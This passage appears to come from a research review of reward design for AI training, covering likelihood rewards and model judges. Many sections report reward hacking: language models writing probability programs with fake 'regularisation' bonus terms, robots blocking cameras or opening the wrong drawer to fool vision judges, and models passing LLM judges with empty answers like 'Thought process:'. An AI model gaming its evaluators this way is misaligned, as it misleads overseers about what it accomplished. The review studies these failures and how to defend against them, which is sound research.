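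All of these rewards give one score to a whole piece of reasoning, which may contain both useful steps and mistakes. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) starts from the log-probability of the reference answer and adjusts the credit for each token. It computes the probability of each reasoning token twice, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once under the original model without it. Tokens that are more probable when the prompt includes the answer get more credit. The adjustment is at most 10%, so a token in better-than-average reasoning always gets positive credit.

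Piao and Park compared this with simpler rewards on 11 benchmarks, using the same 21,204 training questions each time:

| Reward | Mathematics and science | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Right or wrong | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log-probability of the answer | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| GeneralThinker | 34.0% | 37.0% |

The plain log-probability reward matched the right-or-wrong reward on mathematics and science and beat it on all four general benchmarks. The evidence for token-level credit is weaker. More than half of its 2.5-point gain in mathematics and science comes from AMC 2023, a set of only 40 contest problems, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of four problems. Without limits on the adjustment, training became unstable and the general average fell to 34.3%.

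Piao and Park acknowledge that the token-level signal may favour words that reveal the answer over words that help to find it. For example, "so the total is 42" becomes much more probable when the prompt contains the answer 42, whether or not the earlier steps justify it. Scoring only the reference answer avoids this problem, because the answer never appears in the prompt.

### When the agent writes the scoring model

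In scientific modelling, the data are fixed and the agent writes a model to explain them. The model can be a probabilistic program, which describes how the data could have arisen and lets a computer calculate the data's probability under that description. A natural reward is the log of this probability, averaged over everything the program leaves uncertain. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, trained a language model with this reward, and the model soon produced programs that output impossible probabilities.

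The data were the results of three tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Qwen3-4B wrote programs in PyMC, a widely used modelling library, and a separate procedure estimated the likelihood that each program gave to the tosses. An honest program might assume that every bias is equally likely. The first row of this table shows the probabilities it gives, and the other rows show what happens if the program breaks the rules:

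| Program | Three heads | Two heads and a tail, in a given order | Total over all eight results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.250 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Counts the data twice | 0.143 | 0.010 | 0.34 |
| Reads the data first, then predicts them exactly | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Honest, plus a bonus of 9.21 nats | 2,500 | 833 | 10,000 |

Karwowski and colleagues call a program a case of likelihood hacking if the likelihoods it assigns to all possible data don't add up to 1. The log-probability is then no longer a proper scoring rule, because the program can give more probability to one result without taking it from the others. For three coin tosses, the test runs the program on all eight possible results and adds up the likelihoods. The researchers flagged a program if the logarithm of the total was more than 0.05 away from zero, to allow for errors in the estimates.

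Checking the total identifies invalid programs that the score alone would miss. A valid program can't score above zero on coin tosses, because a probability can't exceed 1, so a score of +7.8 for three heads is enough to show that a program is invalid. But the program that reads the data first scores exactly zero, as a perfect prediction would, and only its total of 8 shows that it is invalid. Counting the data twice lowers the score for coin tosses but can raise it for continuous data, because squaring a density above 1 makes it larger.

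By training step 5, one of the eight programs checked in each run had failed the test. The highest scores ranged from +7 to +20 nats, the ceiling the researchers had set to keep training stable. Every program scoring above +3 contained extra terms that added directly to the score, some labelled "regularisation", the name of a legitimate technique for keeping a model simple. One added 9.21 nats whatever the data were.

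The exploit was easy to find, and the prompt listed the PyMC feature for adding such terms as permitted. One program scoring +7.6 appeared at step 0, before training could have had much effect. Across the two runs, 4.6% and 3.6% of the working programs used the feature, whereas a check of seven untrained language models flagged fewer than 1% of their programs for any exploit. But only 106 of about 34,600 working programs scored above zero, and the runs ended after 29 and 28 steps. The runs therefore show that the exploit was found quickly during training, but not how soon it would dominate.

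### A language that rules out the exploits

Karwowski and colleagues designed a small programming language with three restrictions:

- A program must use each data value in exactly one observation, and can't use the value for anything else beforehand.
- A program can't add arbitrary terms to the score.
- A program can score data only with distributions that add up to 1. It can mix two distributions with weights that add up to 1, but can't simply add them together.

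They prove that every program in this language has a total of 1. The first restriction makes the likelihood a product with one factor for each data value, such as p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂). The second keeps anything else out of the product, and the third makes each factor add up to 1 over the possible values. A program can still use earlier data to predict later data, because each value becomes available once the program has scored it.

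When the program's probabilities are guaranteed to sum to one, the identity for proper scoring rules applies again. The average score on new data equals a constant minus KL(data || program), so the agent can raise it only by writing a program that describes the data better.

The researchers applied the same ideas to two real modelling languages, PyMC and Stan. Their PyMC checker rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted an honest program. It can't give a full guarantee, because Python code can alter a model at run time. Stan is more limited and easier to check in advance. In a later audit, 11 of 961 programs from training runs without safeguards failed the eight-result test, compared with none of 638 from runs with them. The runs with safeguards that the researchers describe lasted only 12 steps, so the model had less time to find exploits.

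The restrictions exclude some useful models. Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models and had a language model try to rewrite each one for the restricted version. Of these, 27% needed no changes and another 35% needed only minor edits. The researchers ran the originals and the rewrites to confirm that the results matched. They estimate that the total would rise from 62% to 79.5% with a built-in way to mix distributions and replacements for "improper" priors, which spread belief evenly over an infinite range and so can't add up to 1. A model with an improper prior has no valid likelihood to use as a reward, so excluding it loses little here. Even with both fixes, the restrictions would exclude some models for censored data and for sequences with hidden states, whose standard code adds terms to the score by hand.

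A program whose probabilities total 1 can still be a bad model. If the agent has seen the tosses, it can write a legitimate-looking program that gives that exact result a probability of 1 and the other seven zero. Scoring on new data would penalise such a program, but the training runs scored programs on the training data. With continuous measurements, narrow spikes become a problem again. If scientists record lengths to the nearest millimetre, a program can put a very narrow spike on each whole millimetre and raise its score without limit, even on new data, while its total stays exactly 1. The guarantee also covers only the program's mathematical meaning. Karwowski and colleagues leave numerical errors aside and expect that agents could exploit failures in the procedure that estimates the likelihood.

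### What to keep out of the agent's hands

The scored text is the easiest part to protect. The agent should not see the reference answer while it reasons, or the test data while it writes a model. If measurements are rounded, the score should use the probability of each recorded interval instead of a density. Where several answers are acceptable, scoring against more than one reference would reduce the reward for imitating a particular wording.

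The context is harder to protect, because in reasoning tasks it is what training is supposed to improve. Researchers can still remove some bad incentives, as RLPR does by giving zero reward to reasoning that makes the answer less probable. They can also monitor the length of the reasoning and check a sample of the model's own answers, since falling perplexity would not have shown that the models trained on proofs had stopped reasoning.

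The scorer needs to be a model the agent can't rewrite, or one that changes only in ways that keep its probabilities valid. In VR-CLI, a method Yang and colleagues describe, an agent plans the next chapter of a book and a frozen story generator acts as the scorer. The reward is the percentage by which the plan lowers the generator's perplexity on the real chapter, so a plan that lowers it from 20 to 18 earns a reward of 10. When the learner itself does the scoring, as in RLPR, the fixed reference answer and the automatic rescaling of token probabilities provide much of the same protection. An agent that writes its own scorer has neither the frozen model nor the automatic rescaling, so something outside its control has to check that the probabilities add up to 1.

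## Does a model that judges the result resist exploitation better?

A judge model that is given the goal can recognize that a motionless robot has not done its task, but agents can still learn to produce results that only look right. Robots have learned unfamiliar tasks from one judge's progress estimates alone, but other judges gave high scores to robots that had achieved nothing. Language models have learned to get a judge to accept empty answers such as "Thought process:".

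### From verdict to reward

The simplest model-judged reward is a written score. The judge receives the goal and the attempt, and outputs a score such as "60% complete", or a "yes" or "no" that counts as 1 or 0. In a comparison, the judge receives two attempts, or two moments of one attempt, and picks the one closer to the goal. An attempt's reward can then be the share of comparisons it wins. The training program can also use the probability that the judge assigns to "yes" or "True" instead of the written reply.

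A judge's probabilities can differ even when its written replies are the same. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 2% at one moment and 30% later. It would probably write "no" both times, for a reward of 0, but the log-probability of "yes" rises from −3.91 to −1.20.

*Large Reward Models* (2026) uses one vision-language model to produce a comparison, a progress score and a completion verdict. All three improved robot policies in simulation, and the progress score worked best. On real robots, the paper used progress scores to weight recorded demonstrations for imitation. Scores from an untuned model, Qwen3-VL, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Out of 60 trials, successes rose from 5 to 57 at pulling a tissue from a box but fell from 28 to 11 at opening a drawer. Scores from a version tuned for robot videos improved results on all four tasks.

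### The probability of "True"

TOPReward, from Chen and colleagues, uses vision-language models without further training and rewards a robot with log p("True"). The model judges from the video so far whether the task is complete, so the reward can rise as the robot makes progress.

TOPReward scores a single token, "True", so a longer video adds no terms to the reward. The log-likelihood of the video itself would be a sum over all its frames, which mostly show background. TOPReward's score also depends on the goal. For 150 videos of successful attempts, the average reward was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which makes "True" about 29 times as probable with the right one. A video model that doesn't take the instruction as input would give each video the same likelihood either way.

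Chen and colleagues also tried scoring how likely the words of the instruction were given the video, and this worked less well. They suggest that an object's name becomes likely as soon as the object is visible. If the instruction is to peel an apple, a video showing an apple makes the word "apple" probable whether or not the robot peels anything.

They compared TOPReward with Generative Value Learning (GVL), which shows a model the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks it to write a completion percentage for each. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the true order of the frames, averaged over 33 collections of robot videos:

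| Model | GVL's written percentages | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The two open models apparently contain information about progress that is missing from the numbers they write. Gemini did better with written percentages, which Chen and colleagues suspect is partly because Google's interface puts every prompt into a chat format. Adding such a format to Qwen3-VL-8B's prompt cut its correlation from 0.95 to 0.50 on another set of videos, so the reward depends heavily on the prompt's format.

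A score that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect correlation on this test, because all the videos show successful attempts. Telling success from failure is harder. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, a score combining several of Qwen3-VL-8B's answer probabilities ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time, compared with 73% for GVL.

Chen and colleagues then used TOPReward to decide which parts of 50 demonstrations per task a robot should copy most closely. They weighted each step by exp(0.2 × the change in log-probability), capped at 2. On six real tasks with ten trials each, the total score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60. This shows that the reward is useful for recorded data, but it provides little evidence about exploitation, because the demonstrations were fixed and the robot could not search for behaviour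 that the judge wrongly scores highly.

### Forty tasks and no other reward

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, gave robots that opportunity. Their judge, also called SOLE-R1, is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned on 1.2 million examples of reasoning about 41,000 robot videos. At each step it receives the first frame, some recent frames and its previous estimate. It writes down what has changed and then gives a progress score from −100 to 100. The robot's reward is this score, limited to a fixed range and rescaled.

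Schroeder and colleagues tested 40 tasks, such as opening drawers, pressing buttons and lifting objects, in four simulators and on real robot arms. The robots began with random actions and had no demonstrations or signal of success. An attempt counted as a success if the robot met the goal even briefly.

With SOLE-R1 as the judge, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. GPT-5 and Gemini received only the current and previous frames from an outside camera, but this setup had worked best for them in a preliminary test. Both are 2025 models, so the results are better evidence of the value of specialised training than of what the best general models can do now.

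To find out why robots failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success with true success. Perceived success is the highest progress score the judge gave in each attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is calculated the same way from the simulator's or the researchers' own measure. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot has exploited the judge. If both are low, the judge correctly gave low scores, but they were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

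Most of the failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were cases of exploitation, while most of SOLE-R1's were cases of a weak signal. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by the judge's main error:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as a latch opening | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
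| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Saw a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

A judge might, for example, mistake a gripper that hides an object from the camera for one that has lifted it. *RoboReward* (2026) reports similar errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding the toy monkey it was meant to place on the towel below, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as asked. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward from an untuned judge rose throughout training on an assembly task, even though the robot never completed it.

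TOPReward was also among the judges in the 40-task comparison. It had done well on recorded videos, but robots that learned by trial and error with it as their reward had almost no success on any task. Schroeder and colleagues don't say in their written analysis whether the signal was too weak or the robots exploited it. The probability of "True" may stay extremely low throughout a robot's early attempts, with differences that are mostly noise, or the robot may find a pose that makes "True" probable without completing the task.

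### Why a judge needs to see failures

To give SOLE-R1 examples of failure, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations at every stage of a task. In some of the resulting videos, a gripper reaches an object but fails to grasp it, or grasps it and then drops it. They couldn't re-enact the real videos, so they played short stretches of them backwards and labelled these as lost progress.

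When the judge was trained on the expert videos and reversed clips but not the real failures, robots exploited it much more often. They hovered near objects, lined themselves up with targets or blocked the camera's view, and the judge counted this as progress.

The likely reason is that some things always occur together in expert videos. When an expert's gripper closes around a drawer handle, the drawer opens a moment later. A judge trained only on expert videos can therefore predict progress equally well from the gripper's position or from the drawer's. But an agent that is still learning often reaches the handle without opening the drawer. Reversed clips don't help, since the gripper and the drawer still move together in them. VIPER had a related problem in Pong, where its video model's training videos never showed the opponent scoring.

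Removing SOLE-R1's general training on spatial relations and on changes between images led to less success and more exploitation. Its scores became flatter and noisier without the written reasoning, so more robots failed for lack of a signal. Schroeder and colleagues warn that robots can still exploit the full version in unfamiliar situations.

### When the agent produces the evidence

In Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, the agent is itself a video generator. It receives a picture of a maze and generates a video of an object moving to the exit. The researchers first used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to judge whether each video solved its maze. They then tried a reward that tracks the object and compares its path with the correct one. The results for ordinary grid mazes were:

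| Training | Followed the correct path exactly | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 76.4% |
| Rewarded by the judge | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| Rewarded for the tracked path | 61.1% | 75.0% |

Training on the judge's reward made the generator worse. It learned to produce videos of smooth, confident movement along wrong paths, which the judge scored highly. The judge gave one video with visible glitches a perfect score and wrote that it had none.

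A robot can change what the camera sees only by acting in the world, but a video generator controls every pixel, including the maze walls. Liu and colleagues therefore added a term to the path reward that favors keeping the maze unchanged, so the generator could not gain by removing a wall in a later frame. A larger judge than Qwen2.5-VL might have done better, but they did not test one.

### Opening the wrong drawer

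Comparing perceived and true success reveals exploitation only if true success stays low. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found cases where training raised both true success and exploitation. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but sometimes opened the upper one instead. Luo and colleagues trained it with two judges: Robometer, the progress model that Dream2Reward was tested against, and RoboReward-8B, which scores robot videos from 1 to 5.

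| Reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23% | 26% |
| The simulator's own measure | 31% | 16% |

Someone who checked only the success rate would have concluded that the judges worked. The same thing happened on a real robot, where policies opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training with Robometer in simulation, up from 8% before.

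A test of the judge's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because most of the robot's failures were weak attempts that any judge would score low. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same formula as for the optimum under a KL penalty, in which training multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(reward/b) and rescales. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt got the average score for its kind, b = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, both at the expense of the feeble attempts. An exploit can therefore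 become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the behaviour it replaces.

This suggests a check that researchers can run before training. They run the untrained policy a few hundred times, label each outcome, and see whether the judge scores any kind of failure above the attempts that failure competes with. The check gave the right answer in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and seven of those answers were predicted in advance. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted that training would make the policy stack the wrong block more often, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%.

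They also found a fix for simulated training. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, and Robometer scores the redrawn frames. Opening the wrong drawer then gets a low score, because the redrawn frames show it closed. When the untrained policy opened the wrong drawer, its score averaged 0.19, compared with 0.27 over all its attempts. After training with this reward, the robot opened the right drawer 31% of the time and the wrong one 16% of the time, about the same as with the simulator's own measure.

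### Answers that say nothing

Models that judge written answers can be fooled even when they are shown the correct answer, as they often are. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that stopped solving problems when trained with such a judge. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers like "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct.

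Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty answers of this kind, including a colon and a blank space. On one multi-subject question set, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.7%. Bigger judges were not reliably safer, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9%. Letting the judge reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help.

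More training made the judges harder to exploit. The researchers cut 20,000 solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Judges trained on this mixture rejected nearly all the empty answers and still agreed closely with people on real ones. As with SOLE-R1, the remedy was to train the judge on the kind of failure that an agent would try.

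### Which flaw will an agent find first?

A judge may accept many kinds of empty answer, but an agent can exploit only the ones it tries. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether this makes exploitation predictable. Before training, they measured how often the agent produced each of 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer, and how often the judge accepted each one. They multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure, the rate at which an exploit earns rewards.

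For example, training used 256 answers per step. An exploit that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about 6 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time earns about 0.7, even though the judge accepts it more often.

The agent, a small language model called Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never produced such answers by itself, so in most runs Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a mixture of its own correct solutions and the 14 exploits. Each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They then trained the agent for 300 steps on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The 36 main runs used seven judges, ranging from half a billion to 35 billion parameters. Three of these runs were controls without the planted exploits.

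The agent exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the agent produced most often in only two. Lyu and colleagues counted an exploit as having taken hold once its share of the test answers was at least 5 percentage points above its starting share in two tests in a row.

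All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the agent had solved only once or twice in eight attempts before fine-tuning. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of answers, an accepted one gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

q was about 0.2 on hard problems, giving a weight of 1.9, and about 0.64 on easy ones, giving 0.7. An accepted exploit therefore affected training much more when honest attempts usually failed.

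A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier, which its developers fine-tuned to check answers, judged ordinary answers more accurately than the model it was built from (98% against 93%). But it accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer to 63% of problems, while the original model accepted it for 13%. On hard problems, the agent exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. It never exploited xVerify, a judge with half a billion parameters that accepted each of the 14 exploits on at most 0.4% of problems.

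When Lyu and colleagues added a rule to block the winning exploit in two of the runs, another exploit took over only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. About a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in their main runs were planted exploits, far more than ordinary training data would contain. In six further runs they planted only two kinds of exploit, which together made up under 4% of the examples, and exposure again predicted the winning exploit in all six. The method can't predict an exploit that nobody has thought to measure.

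### What the training record cannot reveal

During training, researchers see the verdicts but usually don't know which ones are wrong, so they may not notice if accuracy falls while the reward rises. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how this can happen with a judge that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. Suppose training raises the share of accepted answers from 50% to 60%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The reward has improved, but the share of all answers that are correct has fallen from 45% to 42%.

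They prove that no monitor can detect this from the judge's verdicts and the training data alone, because that record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on that record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. The proof assumes nothing else is known about which answers are correct. In practice, a person would notice that "Thought process:" is not an answer, and even a few such checks supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues used these checks to correct a language model's training, which reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

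### Two ways to go wrong

The failures of judges differ from those of likelihood rewards. The table gives the scores one would expect for four things a robot might do when asked to open a drawer:

| Behaviour | Likelihood of the video | Verdict on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Rests without moving | High, since pauses are easy to predict | Low |
| Opens the drawer in an unusual way | Low | High |
| Opens the wrong drawer smoothly | High, if the training videos show similar movements | Often high |
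| Blocks the camera's view of the drawer | Low, unless experts often do the same | Sometimes high |

A likelihood reward gets all its information about the goal from the data or the prompt. VIPER's agents learned tasks because its training videos showed experts doing them, and some of its robots stood still because those experts also paused. A model that judges the result is given the goal directly and can reward a solution that no demonstration contains. But it infers success from how the result looks, and an agent in training can learn to make the result look right without achieving the goal.

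Better models would also improve a reward that judges the result more than one based on likelihood. If a judge were always right about whether the robot had done the task, the robot could exploit only what the instruction left out. A perfect density model would still give its highest score to the mode, even if the mode was useless.

Few experiments compare likelihood rewards with models that judge the result on the same tasks. In the closest robotics comparison, by Li and colleagues, agents did better with ReWiND's progress estimates than with VIPER's likelihood. But the two scoring models differed in design and training, and all the agents also received a reward for success, so the result may depend on how the rewards were weighted. In language, RLPR's reward did slightly better than a trained verifier, but that reward measures the likelihood of a reference answer rather than of the agent's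 own text.

SOLE-R1's 40 tasks would have been a good test, but Schroeder and colleagues compared SOLE-R1 only with other judges. A fairer comparison would use one model to compute both the probability of the frames and the probability of "True", then train agents on each with the same exploration bonus. Chen and colleagues came closest by scoring the instruction and the word "True" with the same kind of model, but they measured the likelihood of the instruction rather than the video, and they did not train an agent to raise it.

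## Do model judges also favour typical answers?

Asking a model for a verdict, instead of using its likelihood as the reward, weakens the preference for typical text but does not always remove it. Several judges favour predictable text more than people do, although this preference was small or absent in a direct test on short stories. The people whose ratings go into training data also tend to favour predictable text. Trained models give less varied answers than untrained ones, but much of the variety disappears before training uses judges or human preferences.

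### Familiar text and a judge's own text

A judge that always chose the text with the lower perplexity, meaning the text it predicts better, would rank texts exactly as an averaged likelihood reward does.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) examines perplexity as part of a study of why model judges favour their own writing. The study used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. As the judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap doesn't prove bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs and many of the exceptions may have been close calls.

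To separate the effect of familiarity from that of authorship, Wataoka and colleagues measured the perplexity of both answers under each of six open models, grouped the pairs by the difference, and counted how often the model chose the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one. Four of the six favoured it more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, those four judges chose their own text about as often as text by other models. Every judge also assigned its own text lower perplexity on average, so a preference for familiar text could produce self-preference even if the judge couldn't tell which text was its own.

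This test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest apparent bias, because its perplexities weren't available. The test also didn't alter the perplexity of any answer, so something correlated with perplexity could be responsible. For example, a judge may assign a text high perplexity because it lacks knowledge of the subject. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) estimated the causal effect of perplexity in search systems built on language models, which also score text. Lower perplexity raised a document's relevance score, but only weakly.

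### Is the judge's own text simply better?

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with known correct answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but those answers were often better. Judges favoured their own answers without justification mainly on problems they did poorly on, and they did so less when they reasoned at length before the verdict.

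A judge that can't solve a problem may accept any plausible wrong answer, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. This removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on competition mathematics, but seven of 11 models still significantly favoured their own answers on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

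*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that familiarity still matters after controlling for quality. The researchers had four families of open models judge answers in every combination of judge and writer. Answers from the judge's own family received 55.1% of the available support on average, and answers from other families received 48.3%. Every family judged and wrote equally often, so a family that wrote better answers couldn't produce this gap. Adding human verdicts on quality to the analysis did not shrink the effect, but adding the answers' likelihood under the judge shrank it by 61%. The researchers treat that figure as a description rather than proof that familiarity caused the preference.

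Familiarity does not seem to be the only reason judges favour their own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether computer code would pass particular tests, which a program could check. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to the judge, nine open models were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was only 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on following instructions. For code, it was 1.88 when the judge identified the output as its own and 0.72 when it didn't.

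Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7. After adjusting for quality and strictness, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average preference for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points. This fits the familiarity explanation, since no model had written the sentences it was judging. But labelling a selection as the judge's own rather than another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points, whoever had made it, which shows that a judge can favour work labelled as its own even when the wording isn't familiar.

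### A direct test on stories

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether model judges prefer predictable writing when none of it is their own. They used versions of two families of small language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from different stages of training. Each version judged 200 pairs of short stories by the other family, and the researchers estimated how its choices changed with predictability, holding length fixed.

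The stories in the average pair read by OLMo-2 differed in predictability by 0.40 nats per token. The final OLMo-2 judge was about 3 percentage points more likely to rate the more predictable story as better than if predictability had made no difference. The final Zephyr judge favoured the less predictable story by about the same amount, and neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. An averaged likelihood reward would have chosen the more predictable story every time. Training also did little to increase the preference for predictable stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini put the upper limit on any increase at about 5 points, even for pairs that differed widely in predictability.

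The models were small, and the stories came from only ten prompts. Each pair also contained stories from different stages of training, so a preference for one stage's style could have hidden a preference for predictable stories.

The researchers tried to remove that problem by creating less predictable stories with a single Zephyr model. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map showed a river that had not existed for centuries, and then the river was missing from the same map. Without knowing which story was which, the two researchers preferred the ordinary version in all four pairs they sampled. They also compared ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and preferred the more predictable one in three of four pairs. This is weak evidence, because there were so few pairs and the researchers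 were the only raters, but it shows how a judge could favour predictable stories for good reasons. It also fits the ratings of GPT-2 text, which rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell.

Asking the judge to reward creativity didn't solve the problem. When asked whether a story or the same words in random order was more creative, one Zephyr version chose the random order 87% of the time.

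### Typical answers in human ratings

Many reward models learn from human ratings, so they can pick up a preference for typical text from people. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the reward as

reward = true quality + w × log p(answer) + noise

Here p is the probability under a base model, which has been trained on large amounts of text but not yet as an assistant, and w is the strength of the bias. The estimate of w comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The comparison used pairs with equal scores for correctness to see whether the more probable answer scored higher for helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

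With w = 0.57, and assuming as usual that the difference in reward equals the log-odds of preference, when two answers differ by one nat per token, people would prefer the more probable one 64% of the time. The average pair of stories differed by 0.40 nats, which would lower the figure to 56%.

Answers matched on correctness can still differ in quality, because some are confusing or badly organised. Clear writing is often more predictable, so some of the estimated bias may be a justified preference for clarity.

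### Three equally good answers

Under a KL penalty of weight b, the typicality term multiplies each answer's original probability by p^(w/b), so among equally good answers the result is

q(answer) ∝ p(answer)^(1 + w/b)

This is the sharpening that a likelihood reward produces, and here it comes from a reward meant to measure quality. Suppose a base model knows three equally funny jokes:

| Training | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
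|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| w = 0.57, b = 0.57 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| w = 0.57, b = 0.1 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| The same, with log p averaged over 100 tokens | 51.0% | 29.7% | 19.3% |

The last row matters because Zhang and colleagues estimated w from the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token joke, the estimate has a hundredth of the effect, so the exponent falls from 6.7 to 1.06. The measured bias therefore supports strong sharpening only for very short answers.

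The effect on long answers can still be larger under GRPO, which magnifies small differences in reward. If eight stories are equally good and the judge scores some higher only because their wording is more typical, those score differences determine the whole update, however small they are.

A reward can also reduce variety without a typicality bias. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the usual training on preferences exaggerates majority preferences. If 60% of people prefer one of two equally probable answers and b = 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 98% of the time. Even a reward for correctness alone can have this effect. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that training is more likely to reinforce correct answers that were already probable, because the model produces them more often. *Expected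 Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising the average reward, whatever the reward measures.

### Many models, one river

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers to lists of numbers that represent meaning, then measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

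The original study compared these scores with scores for answers to unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a better comparison, pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. But when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

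Neither result shows that a reward caused the similarity, and Jiang and colleagues explicitly leave the cause open. They found that judges and reward models agree less with human ratings among answers that people consider about equally good. This is weak evidence that the models prefer typical answers, because correlations usually fall when the items being compared differ less.

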